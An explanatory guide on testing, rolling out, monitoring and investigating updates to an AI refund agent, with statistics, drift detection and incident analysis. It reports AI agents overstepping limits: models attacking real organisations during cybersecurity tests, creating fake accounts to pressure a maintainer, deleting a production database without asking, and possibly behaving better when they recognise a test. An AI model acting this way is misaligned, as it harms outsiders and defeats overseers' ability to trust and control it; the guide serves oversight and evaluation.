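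Repeating every case several times separates real losses from noise. Jon-Paul Cacioli, whom Sheng and Lu cite, measures change through repeated runs and argues that this is more reliable than a single-run flip rate. With five runs per version, the retailer can see whether a case fell from five successes to none or only from four to three. Rerunning only the 12 losses takes fewer runs, but it misses any case where the new version has become unreliable and happened to succeed the first time. A version that fails a case one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but only a 33% chance of passing all five.

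Running the same 500 cases five times still tests only 500 different cases, so counting them as 2,500 in McNemar's test would make the result look far more certain than it is.

The retailer doesn't have to repeat every case equally often. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a tool called optstop that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. But the stopping rule has to be set before testing starts, because a team that checks $p$ after every batch and stops once it looks good will approve more bad versions by luck.

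### Setting an acceptable margin of worsening

The retailer would do better to decide before the test how much worse the new version can acceptably be, and to pass it only if the results rule out anything worse than that. Medical researchers use this approach, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a new treatment isn't unacceptably worse than an existing one. "No significant difference" is a poor criterion for passing, because a test of 20 cases would hardly ever find one.

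In the example the new version leads by 10 cases in 500, or 2 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$\frac{22-12}{500} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{34 - (22-12)^2/500}}{500} = 2.0 \pm 2.3 \text{ points}$$

or from 0.3 points worse to 4.3 points better. The new version passes if the acceptable margin is 1 point and fails if it is 0.2.

The new version passes the 1-point margin only because it did better than the old one in this test. If the two versions were equally good and disagreed as often as they do here, the retailer would need about 5,300 cases to have an 80% chance of confirming that the new one is no more than a point worse. With 500 cases, it could expect to confirm only a margin of about 3.3 points. A retailer with a small log can either accept a loose margin and rely on later stages, or spend longer collecting cases. It shouldn't conclude that the new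 version meets a tight margin just because the test was too small to show that it doesn't.

The margin should depend on the kind of mistake. The retailer can correct a wrongly refused claim with an apology and a payment, so it might accept an increase of half a percentage point in those, or one extra mistake a day if it handles 200 refunds daily. For bad claims paid, it might accept a tenth of a point. For a mistake that strangers can exploit at will, such as paying on an invented approval, the margin should be zero, and any failure that recurs on a rerun should block the release. Even if the new version passes 60 such cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

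### Testing later versions for a known fault

The replay should include any fault that has already caused an incident. AISI did this on a large scale after a security test went wrong in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and reports that no real-world harm resulted. The test conditions were unusually permissive. Internet access was on and the model's cyber safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which counts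 unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

In October AISI published its replay of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It used two kinds of simulated test. One restarted models from the middle of the original incident, using an edited summary of what had happened so far. The other put them into 100 new scenarios with the same incentive to attack an outsider when the assigned target proved too hard. The researchers ran each scenario two to five times per model.

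Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs in the new scenarios. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from none for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A later version can show a known fault more often even as its general abilities improve.

The improvement in the Claude models is hard to interpret because the later models were far more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test and behaving well for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI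 disagree about the explanation. GPT-6 Astra's result is ambiguous for a different reason. In 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might act differently if it believed that the people it was attacking were real.

Several details of the replay apply to much tamer agents:

- GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its usual reason for stopping was a practical obstacle, not that the attack was out of bounds. If a new refund agent fails to pay a bad claim only because the payment tool returned an error, it has not passed.
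- Mythos 5 sometimes continued attacking after the summary explicitly stated that the maintainer was real and off limits. Adding a sentence to the prompt is not a repair until the agent has passed the replay with it.
- Opus 5 rarely attacked in the new scenarios but sometimes continued an attack when it started in the middle of the old one. The retailer should replay a known failure from the beginning and also from just after the first mistake.
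- Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked, it answered that doing so would harm a real person. As with the agents that promised compliance and then broke the rules, its conduct had to be tested directly.

A retailer can make its tests harder to recognise by giving stored cases plausible dates and working order numbers, and by mixing some of them, unmarked, into ordinary claims during the next stage. If the new version follows the policy more often in the replay than on similar live claims, the retailer should rely on the live figure.

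### From watching to acting

When the new version runs alongside the old one, both receive each claim but only the old one can pay. Software intercepts the new version's payments and address changes and returns a realistic confirmation, because an error message would change what the agent does next. The new version also needs its own copy of the memory so that any false rule it saves can't reach the old version, which is still handling money.

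A clerk judges every case on which the two versions disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, because both versions can give the same wrong answer. If they disagree on 10 of the day's 200 claims and the clerk samples another 10, the review takes 40 minutes at two minutes a case. Approving all 200 would take nearly seven hours. But reviewing fewer claims gives the retailer less evidence, because only decisions the clerk has judged count as clean refunds when the retailer updates its prior confidence in the new version.

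Because the retailer runs 20 copies of its agent, it can start the third stage by updating one of them. That copy handles about 10 refunds a day, so with the $100 limit it could lose at most about $1,000 a day. A clerk should still approve its refunds at first. The retailer should assign customers to versions at random, because a record built only on simple claims doesn't show how the new version handles harder ones. Each customer should then stay with the same version, so that someone refused by one can't try the other.

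Testing an updated version on a small share of refunds is safe but slow. A version that gets 2% of refunds wrong has a 36% chance of getting through its first five days, or 50 refunds, without a mistake. Reaching 200 refunds would take 20 days with one updated copy, or 12 days if the retailer ran one copy for ten days and then five copies for two. The retailer should also wait for late complaints before each increase, since a customer may take a week to object to a refusal.

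### Rollback, pinning and retirement dates

Rollback means returning the work to the old version, and it is possible only while the old configuration still exists. The retailer should therefore pin its models by naming exact versions in the settings, so that the old version stays available for both rollback and comparison. It should also save the old prompt, tools and memory, because the old model with a new prompt is a third configuration that nobody has tested.

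The retailer should write down the conditions for rollback before the new version handles its first real refund. They might be a single payment based on an invented approval, or three wrong decisions in a day. The retailer should also rehearse the rollback on one copy and time it. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and in that time the refund agent would complete 200 more actions.

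Switching back to the old version does not recover money already paid or remove what the new version wrote to memory. If the retailer keeps a copy of the memory from the day before launch and a separate list of later entries, it can restore the old agent without losing track of customers who are still waiting.

The retailer can roll back only until the supplier retires the old version, so it should plan backwards from that date. The full test takes ten weeks: two weeks of replay, two weeks of running both versions side by side, 12 days of using the new version on a small share, and 30 days of full use with the old version on standby. A retailer with six months' notice can wait about 16 weeks before it starts. One that was still using the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 5, 2026 had six days before that version shut down, enough for a replay and a few days of running both side by side.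 After the shutdown, its only fallback would be a clerk, so a clerk should approve the new version's refunds until that version has earned the permission itself.

### Sending doubtful cases to the old version

While both versions are available, the retailer could give most cases to the new one and send the riskiest to the old. Sheng and Lu tried this with three updates. They ranked the cases by how much the two models' word-by-word probabilities differed and sent the top 10% to the old model. The table compares this ranking with one based on the new model's own confidence. Choosing at random would have caught about 10% of the negative flips.

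| Update and task | Flips caught by the difference measure | Flips caught by low confidence | Change in accuracy with the difference measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs (MBPP) | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, short programs (HumanEval) | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma update gave a clear net gain, of about three programs out of 164. In the Llama trial, the old model corrected about eight answers but caused errors in about eight others that the new model would have got right. Sheng and Lu also picked the measure for each update after seeing the results, so a company choosing one beforehand should expect to do worse.

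Fallback helps only if the selected cases contain more negative flips than positive ones. The retailer's 500 cases contain 12 negative flips and 22 positive ones, so sending a random tenth of the cases to the old version would on average recover 1.2 and lose 2.2. A simpler rule, splitting cases by topic, might do better. If most of the 12 negative flips concern late deliveries, and a fresh set of cases shows the same pattern, the old version could keep handling late deliveries while the new one handles everything else. The retailer would then have to maintain two configurations, and the arrangement would end when the supplier retired the old model.

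## Detecting drift and unannounced changes

After the new version has taken over, the retailer needs separate checks for two problems. Someone may change the agent's configuration without telling the retailer, or the agent's results may get worse while the configuration stays the same. Software can compare most of the configuration with an approved copy before the agent pays another refund. The retailer can detect worse results only after some customers have received wrong decisions.

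### Fingerprints of the prompt and tools

Pinning an exact model version stops the supplier from moving the retailer to a new release, but it doesn't protect the prompt, tools and settings, which the retailer's own staff can edit. The retailer can detect those edits with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code. Each time the agent starts, software recomputes the hashes of the prompt, the settings and each tool's code, and compares them with those recorded when the agent last qualified. If any differ, the agent isn't running the approved configuration. The agent's memory changes every day by design, so hashing all of it would raise constant alarms, but the retailer can keep the standing rules in a separate file and hash only that.

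In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested checks of this kind in a simulated network of organisations whose agents handle student records. They made three secret changes: running an agent on a different model, replacing its web-search tool with a poisoned version, and adding a hidden instruction to its prompt. They tried each change on five models, with five wordings of the request and three repeats, and a panel of AI judges decided whether each attack had failed.

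| Secret change | Attacks stopped without the check | Attacks stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered prompt | 27% | 100% |

The right-hand column is unsurprising, because the check rejects anything that isn't an exact match. In the middle column, the agents often refused to go along with the poisoned tool, but nothing stopped the replacement model, because it did the job it was given. A retailer that waits for odd behaviour could miss a swap like this for a long time.

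The check has limits outside a simulation. It ran once, when a request first arrived, and did not examine other agents that the request reached later. It also relies on reports from the computer that hosts the agent, so someone who controls that computer can fake them. Nguyen and Husain's software identified the tool by its module and function names, so a tool rewritten under the same names would presumably pass. The retailer should hash the tool's code instead. If another company hosts the tool, the retailer can't see the code, so it has to test the tool with orders whose details it already knows.

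### Asking a rented model the same question every hour

A retailer that rents a model can't detect changes by hashing its files, because the supplier keeps them. It can instead send the model the same questions at regular intervals and compare the answers with a set it collected when the version qualified. Because even an unchanged model may answer the same question in several ways, the retailer has to compare batches of answers rather than single ones.

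The cheapest test for unannounced changes sends the model a single letter. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the prompt "x" to 189 endpoints (each one provider's connection to one model) every hour for more than four months. They asked for a single token (a word or part of one) and recorded the log probabilities, which express how likely the model rated each possible next token. These numbers vary between requests, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's. They found 37 suspected unannounced changes at 29 endpoints, but none at the 19 that OpenAI ran. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year.

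Nobody confirmed those changes. Two of the providers the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They looked for prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first words, even at the setting that makes its output least random. After a tiny change to the model, one of the two words stops appearing. To find such prompts, they sent each candidate three times and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a January 29 redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter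 Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The researchers found suitable prompts for only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, and they could not use two others because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which contained the first word.

Both methods are so sensitive that an alarm is only weak evidence of a change in how the agent handles refunds. In laboratory tests they often detected a single step of further training, and neither can distinguish a new model from new hardware. The retailer could sensibly run the cheap probe every hour and also keep about 50 stored refund claims with known answers. It would run these claims through the whole agent once a week, and again whenever the hourly probe raises an alarm, to get some idea of whether a change matters for refunds.

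### Which model is answering

A supplier, or a reseller between the supplier and the retailer, might also use a cheaper model for only some requests. Comparing current outputs with earlier ones won't reveal this if it has been happening since the start. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that uses only the returned text.

The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences between providers, such as a setting that makes answers more varied, can shift the scores of all the answers, so the test first adjusts for any shared shift. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and flags the provider if there are more than the advertised model produces under a range of normal settings.

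With 200 requests per audit, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. The researchers also simulated a dishonest provider that sent one request in ten to a substitute model. The test caught this in at least 69% of audits for 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The other three combinations all involved the same substitute, the previous release of the advertised model at the same size. In one of them, the test never caught the substitution at one request in ten, and caught it in 7% of audits at one in four. Substituting the previous release is the case closest to a supplier quietly serving last year's version. The test also requires the model's weights, so it can't check a closed commercial model.

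A dishonest supplier could try to recognise test questions and answer only those with the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this evasion among others. A prompt that is just the letter "x" is easy to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and the retailer has plenty of those in its log.

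### Faults behind an unchanged version name

A model's answers can deteriorate even if the supplier keeps the same model and acts in good faith. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The first, which began on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The other two faults came from updates on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the system discard the word the model rated most likely.

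Customers began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. It had trouble telling the first complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

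A small daily probe would probably have missed the first fault for some time. Suppose the retailer sends 15 independent probe requests a day. If the supplier misroutes 0.8% of requests, the chance that at least one probe is affected that day is $1 - 0.992^{15}$, or about 11%. If it misroutes 16%, the chance is 93%. In practice, a customer whose request reached the wrong server was likely to return to it, so requests were not independent, and the fault was worse for some customers while others saw nothing. The retailer should therefore spread its probes over many separate sessions and over the day.

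Probing only the model can also miss a fault in the harness. Anthropic reports that the changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 did not affect direct access to the model through its API. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning from idle sessions got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. At least some of the stored claims should therefore be run through the full agent, including in long conversations with a pause in the middle.

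### Signals that results are getting worse

Results can also deteriorate when every hash matches and the model hasn't changed. There is no settled method for detecting this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It found that validated methods for monitoring deployed AI were only beginning to appear, and it lists drift detection among the open problems.

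The retailer has several signals available, and each can mislead it.

| Signal | What it counts | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Decisions that a clerk edits during review | The count falls if the agent improves, but also if the clerk stops reading carefully. |
| Overrides | Cases that a clerk takes over or reverses | A cautious new clerk raises the count. An awkward override screen lowers it. |
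| Complaints | Customers who object | Hardly anyone complains about an undeserved refund, and other complaints may arrive a week late. |
| Quality scores | Marks from a person or a model for accuracy, use of policy, tone and so on | A scoring model may share the agent's blind spots or change after an update of its own. An average can hide a fall in one quality. |

Complaints are the only one of these signals that doesn't depend on the retailer's own reviewers, so they are useful for catching wrongly refused claims, even though they arrive late. The retailer still depends on someone inside the company to notice bad claims that were paid.

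### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Suppose the agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, while the clerk, who has come to trust it, now catches only 30% of its mistakes instead of 90%. The clerk corrects 0.9% of decisions both before and after, so the retailer can't detect the rise from the correction rate unless it also knows what share of mistakes the clerk catches.

Hsu and colleagues propose measuring directly whether reviewers approve actions by reflex. The software occasionally shows the reviewer a proposed action with an important error, and blocks the action if the reviewer approves it. For the refund agent, a planted error might be a refund on an order outside the return period. Hsu and colleagues would also look at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers do approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as having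 more autonomy than its settings suggest.

The results also allow a better estimate of the agent's failure rate:

$$\text{true failure rate} \approx \frac{\text{share of decisions corrected}}{\text{share of planted errors caught}}$$

If the clerk corrects 0.5% of decisions and catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the agent's failure rate is about 1%, twice the correction rate. With only 20 planted errors, the uncertainty in the catch rate alone means the failure rate could be from about 0.7% to 1.8%. Collecting that sample takes five days if four errors are planted among 200 decisions each day.

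The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Airports have long experience with this problem. Many use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the system measures screeners' performance and gives them feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. A clerk looking for mistakes in 1% of refunds probably also misses a larger share of them because they are rare.

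*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that planting can reduce the problem as well as measure it. In the first experiment, 102 students searched screens of L-shapes for a letter T that appeared in 10% of trials. Adding 50 planted trials with feedback to the 250 ordinary ones made the students more likely to find the T in the ordinary trials. A second experiment had two possible targets, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials. So a clerk who sees only planted refunds with expired return periods may get better at spotting those and no better at spotting invented approvals. The retailer should vary the planted errors and base them on mistakes the agent has actually made. Four planted refunds a day is a far lower rate than the experiment's 50 in 300 trials, so it may measure the clerk's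 attention without improving it.

Planted errors can test an AI reviewer too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked drafts containing at most one wrong financial figure and could look up lines of the original accounts. With one lookup it caught a third of the planted errors, and with nine it caught all of them. If the retailer has a second model check the refund agent, a tight limit on how many records it can look up could matter as much as the choice of model.

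### A running total of failures

Even with reliable labels, the retailer has to decide when a few extra mistakes are more than bad luck. Statisticians call this change-point detection, and it aims to notice a change quickly without too many false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to E. S. Page's work in 1954 and applies it to language models. A standard tool is the cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total that rises with each failure and falls with each success.

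Suppose careful review puts the refund agent's normal failure rate at 1%. Its 3,000 "clean" actions would then have included about 30 mistakes that nobody noticed. The retailer wants an alarm if the rate reaches 3%. After each decision that someone has checked, the total $S$ changes as follows:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad x_t = \begin{cases} \ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} \approx 1.10 & \text{after a failure} \\[4pt] \ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx -0.020 & \text{after a success} \end{cases}$$

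Each outcome changes the running total by the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome is at a 3% failure rate than at 1%. A failure is three times as likely, so it adds 1.10. A success is slightly less likely, so it subtracts 0.020, and about 54 successes cancel one failure. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise a long run of successes would push it far down and delay the alarm when the failure rate rose.

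If the alarm is set at 4 and the total starts at zero, five failures within 70 decisions would trigger it when the first decision is a failure. The five failures add 5.49 and the 65 successes subtract 1.33, which leaves 4.17. The same five failures spread evenly over 500 decisions would never bring the total above 1.10, because the total would return to zero between failures.

At a 3% failure rate, the total rises by an average of 0.013 per decision, which suggests it would take about 300 decisions to reach the alarm level of 4. The exact average when starting from zero is nearer 260, because the total can't fall below zero. At a 1% failure rate, the total drifts downwards, but an unlucky cluster of failures still sets off a false alarm about once every 8,000 decisions. The table shows the results for other alarm levels if someone checks all 200 decisions a day.

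| Alarm level | Average delay after a rise to 3% | Average time between false alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 185 decisions (0.9 days) | 2,650 decisions (13 days) |
| 4 | 260 decisions (1.3 days) | 8,000 decisions (40 days) |
| 5 | 330 decisions (1.7 days) | 22,500 decisions (16 weeks) |
| 6 | 410 decisions (2 days) | 62,000 decisions (10 months) |

Each extra point on the alarm level adds about 75 decisions to the delay and cuts the rate of false alarms to roughly a third. Level 5 looks like a good choice for small refunds, since waiting 70 decisions longer than at level 4 means about two more mistakes. An agent that can do more damage would justify a lower level. How much autonomy an agent should lose when the alarm sounds is a separate decision.

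The retailer could instead count failures each day and raise an alarm on any day with six or more. It would then detect the rise after about 1.8 days and get a false alarm about every two months. The chart at level 5 is slightly faster and raises false alarms about half as often. The chart also detects changes it wasn't designed for. At level 4, it detects a rise to 2% after about 660 decisions and a jump to 10% after fewer than 50.

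All these figures count checked decisions. If the clerk checks only 20 of the day's 200 decisions, the 260 decisions take 13 days, and by then an agent with a 3% failure rate has made about 78 mistakes. False alarms also become more frequent if the retailer keeps many charts. Ten charts at level 4, each covering 200 decisions a day, would produce a false alarm about every four days. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If customers share a trick that works on the agent, failures will cluster and the alarm may sound earlier, which would be useful.

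Where checking each result takes too long, the retailer could instead chart how unusual the agent's behaviour is. For the refund agent, this might mean watching for an unusual number of order lookups. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses cumulative sums of how surprising an agent's behaviour is compared with its healthy runs, so nobody has to label failures first. Unusual behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so such a chart is better for choosing which cases the clerk should read than for measuring the failure rate.

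A baseline applies to only one configuration. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that if a monitor keeps comparing a new model with the old model's normal behaviour, it will produce false alarms or, worse, false assurance. The paper requires the owner to discard the old baseline and build a new one during requalification. The retailer should do the same with its 1% baseline.

### Whether the agent, the work or the standard changed

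An alarm shows that the recorded failure rate has probably risen, but it doesn't show why. The agent may have become worse at the same work, the work may have become harder, or the people or models judging the agent may have become stricter.

To test the first explanation, the retailer can rerun stored cases that the agent used to get right. If the agent now gets more of them wrong than ordinary variation would explain, the agent itself has changed, even if every hash matches. The likely causes are the supplier's systems, an outside tool, or something saved in the agent's memory. Rerunning the cases with an old copy of the memory can show whether the memory is the cause.

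If the agent still does well on stored cases, the retailer should check whether the mix of work has changed. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of ordinary claims wrong and 10% of claims about late deliveries. When late deliveries make up 5% of claims, the overall failure rate is just under 1%. If a postal strike raises their share to 25%, the overall rate rises to 2.9%, even though the agent handles each kind of claim as well as before. The retailer would see this at once if it kept a separate failure rate for each kind of claim.

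Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot of this second situation in *The Digital Apprentice*. They set up an agent to give advice in the style of a particular professional and had another model score its answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average was 0.957 on familiar topics and fell only to 0.930 on a new topic area, but there the agent scored 0.770 for giving a clear and realistic next step and 0.870 for staying within safe limits. The other four qualities must have averaged about 0.985, so the overall average hid most of the problem. After they switched to a method that combines several differently framed answers, the score for next steps rose to 0.905 and the average returned to 0.957.

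The pilot gives a good reason to chart each quality separately, but it is weak evidence that the repair works. It used about 40 prompts from one collection of material, a model scored the answers before any human had checked them, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. They also introduced the change in topic themselves, so the pilot doesn't show how quickly their system would have detected it or how often it would have raised a false alarm.

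To test the third explanation, the retailer can mix old decisions into the current reviewer's work, without labeling them as old, and compare the new marks with the original ones. If a clerk now rejects decisions that an earlier clerk accepted under the same policy, the standard has changed. The same check works on a scoring model after its supplier updates it. Weber and Taneja recommend rescoring past results when the criteria change, so that old and new figures can be compared. But rescoring isn't enough if the retailer has deliberately tightened its refund policy. The agent also needs the new rules in its prompt, and that edit puts its refund permission back under review.

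## Judging an incident: cause, scope and response

A running total of failures suits an agent whose mistakes are small and frequent, but one mistake can be serious enough to need a decision of its own. Suppose the refund agent, which can look up orders, gives a stranger another customer's home address and order history. The retailer now has an incident, a single event that did serious harm or could have done, and four questions to answer:

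1. How bad was it, and how bad could it have been?
2. Did the cause lie in the model's conduct, excessive permissions, a faulty environment, an attacker or an operator?
3. Which other agents share that cause?
4. What must stop now, before anyone knows the cause?

The retailer has to decide within minutes what to stop, while it is still guessing about severity, cause and scope. Anthropic and OpenAI were both in this position in 2026, after models under test broke into other organisations' computers. Both misjudged the problem at first.

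### One severe act and an unchanged failure rate

On the retailer's cumulative-sum chart, the disclosure adds 1.10 to the total, the same as a $15 refund paid by mistake, and an alarm set at 5 stays silent. The chart counts failures and ignores what they cost. The expected loss per action takes both into account:

$$E[L] = \sum_k p_k L_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the chance of a mistake of kind $k$ and $L_k$ is its cost. If 1% of actions go wrong and each mistake costs $30, the expected loss is $0.30 per action, or $60 a day at 200 actions a day. Adding a one-in-10,000 chance of a disclosure that costs $50,000 raises the failure rate from 1% to 1.01%, but it raises the expected loss to $5.30 per action, or $1,060 a day.

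The retailer can't delay its response until it has measured the risk more precisely. One disclosure in about 3,000 actions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 120,000 to one in 540, and narrowing that range would take several more disclosures.

A severe act can also reveal something about the agent that thousands of ordinary actions did not. Suppose an agent that reliably checks customers' identity would make this mistake once in a million actions, while an agent that gives way to a persistent stranger would make it once in a thousand. Before the refund agent started work, the retailer put the chance that it was the second kind at 1%. After 3,000 clean actions, that chance fell to about 0.05%. The single disclosure raises it to about 34%.

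Those rates are invented, and the result depends on the thousandfold gap between them. The gap is that wide only for acts a sound agent almost never commits, so a mistaken $15 refund would barely change the estimate. But a one-in-three chance that the agent will give addresses to anyone who insists is a good reason to revoke its access to customer records, even after a single such failure.

### Why near misses count

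The harm an act does often depends on luck. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The registry removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to inspect it. The model's conduct did not ensure that the first systems to install the package would be isolated. The severity of the act therefore depends on who could have installed the package as well as who did.

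A near miss is an event in which a control or luck prevented harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the example of an internal agent whose commands had stopped responding. The agent issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI classed the event as low-severity. That may be right because the command was confined to one machine, but the time-out doesn't justify the rating, since the next such command might run.

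Near misses are also more common than disasters, so they give earlier warning. If a filter catches 95 of every 100 replies that contain another customer's details, the retailer should expect about 19 blocked replies for each one that gets out. A retailer that counts only disclosures would ignore all 19. It should count each blocked reply as a failure by the agent as well as a success for the filter, because counting only the success would hide a decline in the agent's performance.

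### Five places to look for a cause

The table shows how each of the five possible causes applies to the disclosed address. If other agents share the cause, that is a reason to act on them too.

| Possible cause | What it might mean here | How to check | Who else shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's conduct | The agent noticed that the caller's details didn't match and replied anyway | Replay the conversation several times, changing one detail at a time | Every copy with the same model, prompt and harness |
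| Excessive permissions | The lookup tool opens any customer's record, not just the caller's | List what the credential allows and compare it with what the job needs | Every agent with that credential or a similar one |
| Faulty environment | The order system returned the wrong record | Look up orders with known answers | Everyone and everything that uses the order system |
| An attacker | The stranger posed as the customer | Search other conversations for the same approach | Every agent that reads messages from strangers |
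| An operator | A clerk had switched off the identity check | Compare the settings log with the approved configuration | Every agent that the clerk, or the same procedure, set up |

Several of these factors can contribute to the same incident, so the retailer should ask of each one whether the disclosure would still have happened without it. If limiting the tool to the caller's own record would have prevented the disclosure, excessive permission was a cause, however badly the agent behaved.

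The loss of PocketOS's production database in April 2026 had two such causes. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment. It deleted a storage volume without asking, wrongly assuming that this would affect only the test environment. The agent used an access key that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, but the key also allowed it to delete production data. The deletion also erased the volume's backups. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data.

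A key restricted to web domains would have stopped the deletion, and so would an agent that asked first. If PocketOS fixed only the key, the agent could still do something else destructive on a guess. If it only replaced the model, the next agent to find the key could delete the database again. The causes also differ in scope, since the agent's conduct matters for every job given to that model in that harness, while the key's permissions matter for every person or program able to use it. Railway's recovery of the data reduced the loss but is not evidence in favour of either the agent or the key.

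### Anthropic's first explanation and its second

Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. In each evaluation, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in Anthropic's released products, because the aim was to measure the model itself.

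On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on July 27. When it published its account on July 30, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

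Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published the harmful software. It then used access gained from one of the 15 systems to enter a security company's database.
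- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left access open. In their written reasoning, the models often described the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped without being told to.

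By September, Anthropic gave much more weight to the models' own conduct. It had tested whether Mythos 5's explanation for its actions held up. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the run on its own, judged 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, and made the signs that the internet was real more obvious. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of restarts with or without the clearer signs. A statement that the host was definitely on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the software by the original route, although in 22% of those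 restarts it looked for a simulated way to do so.

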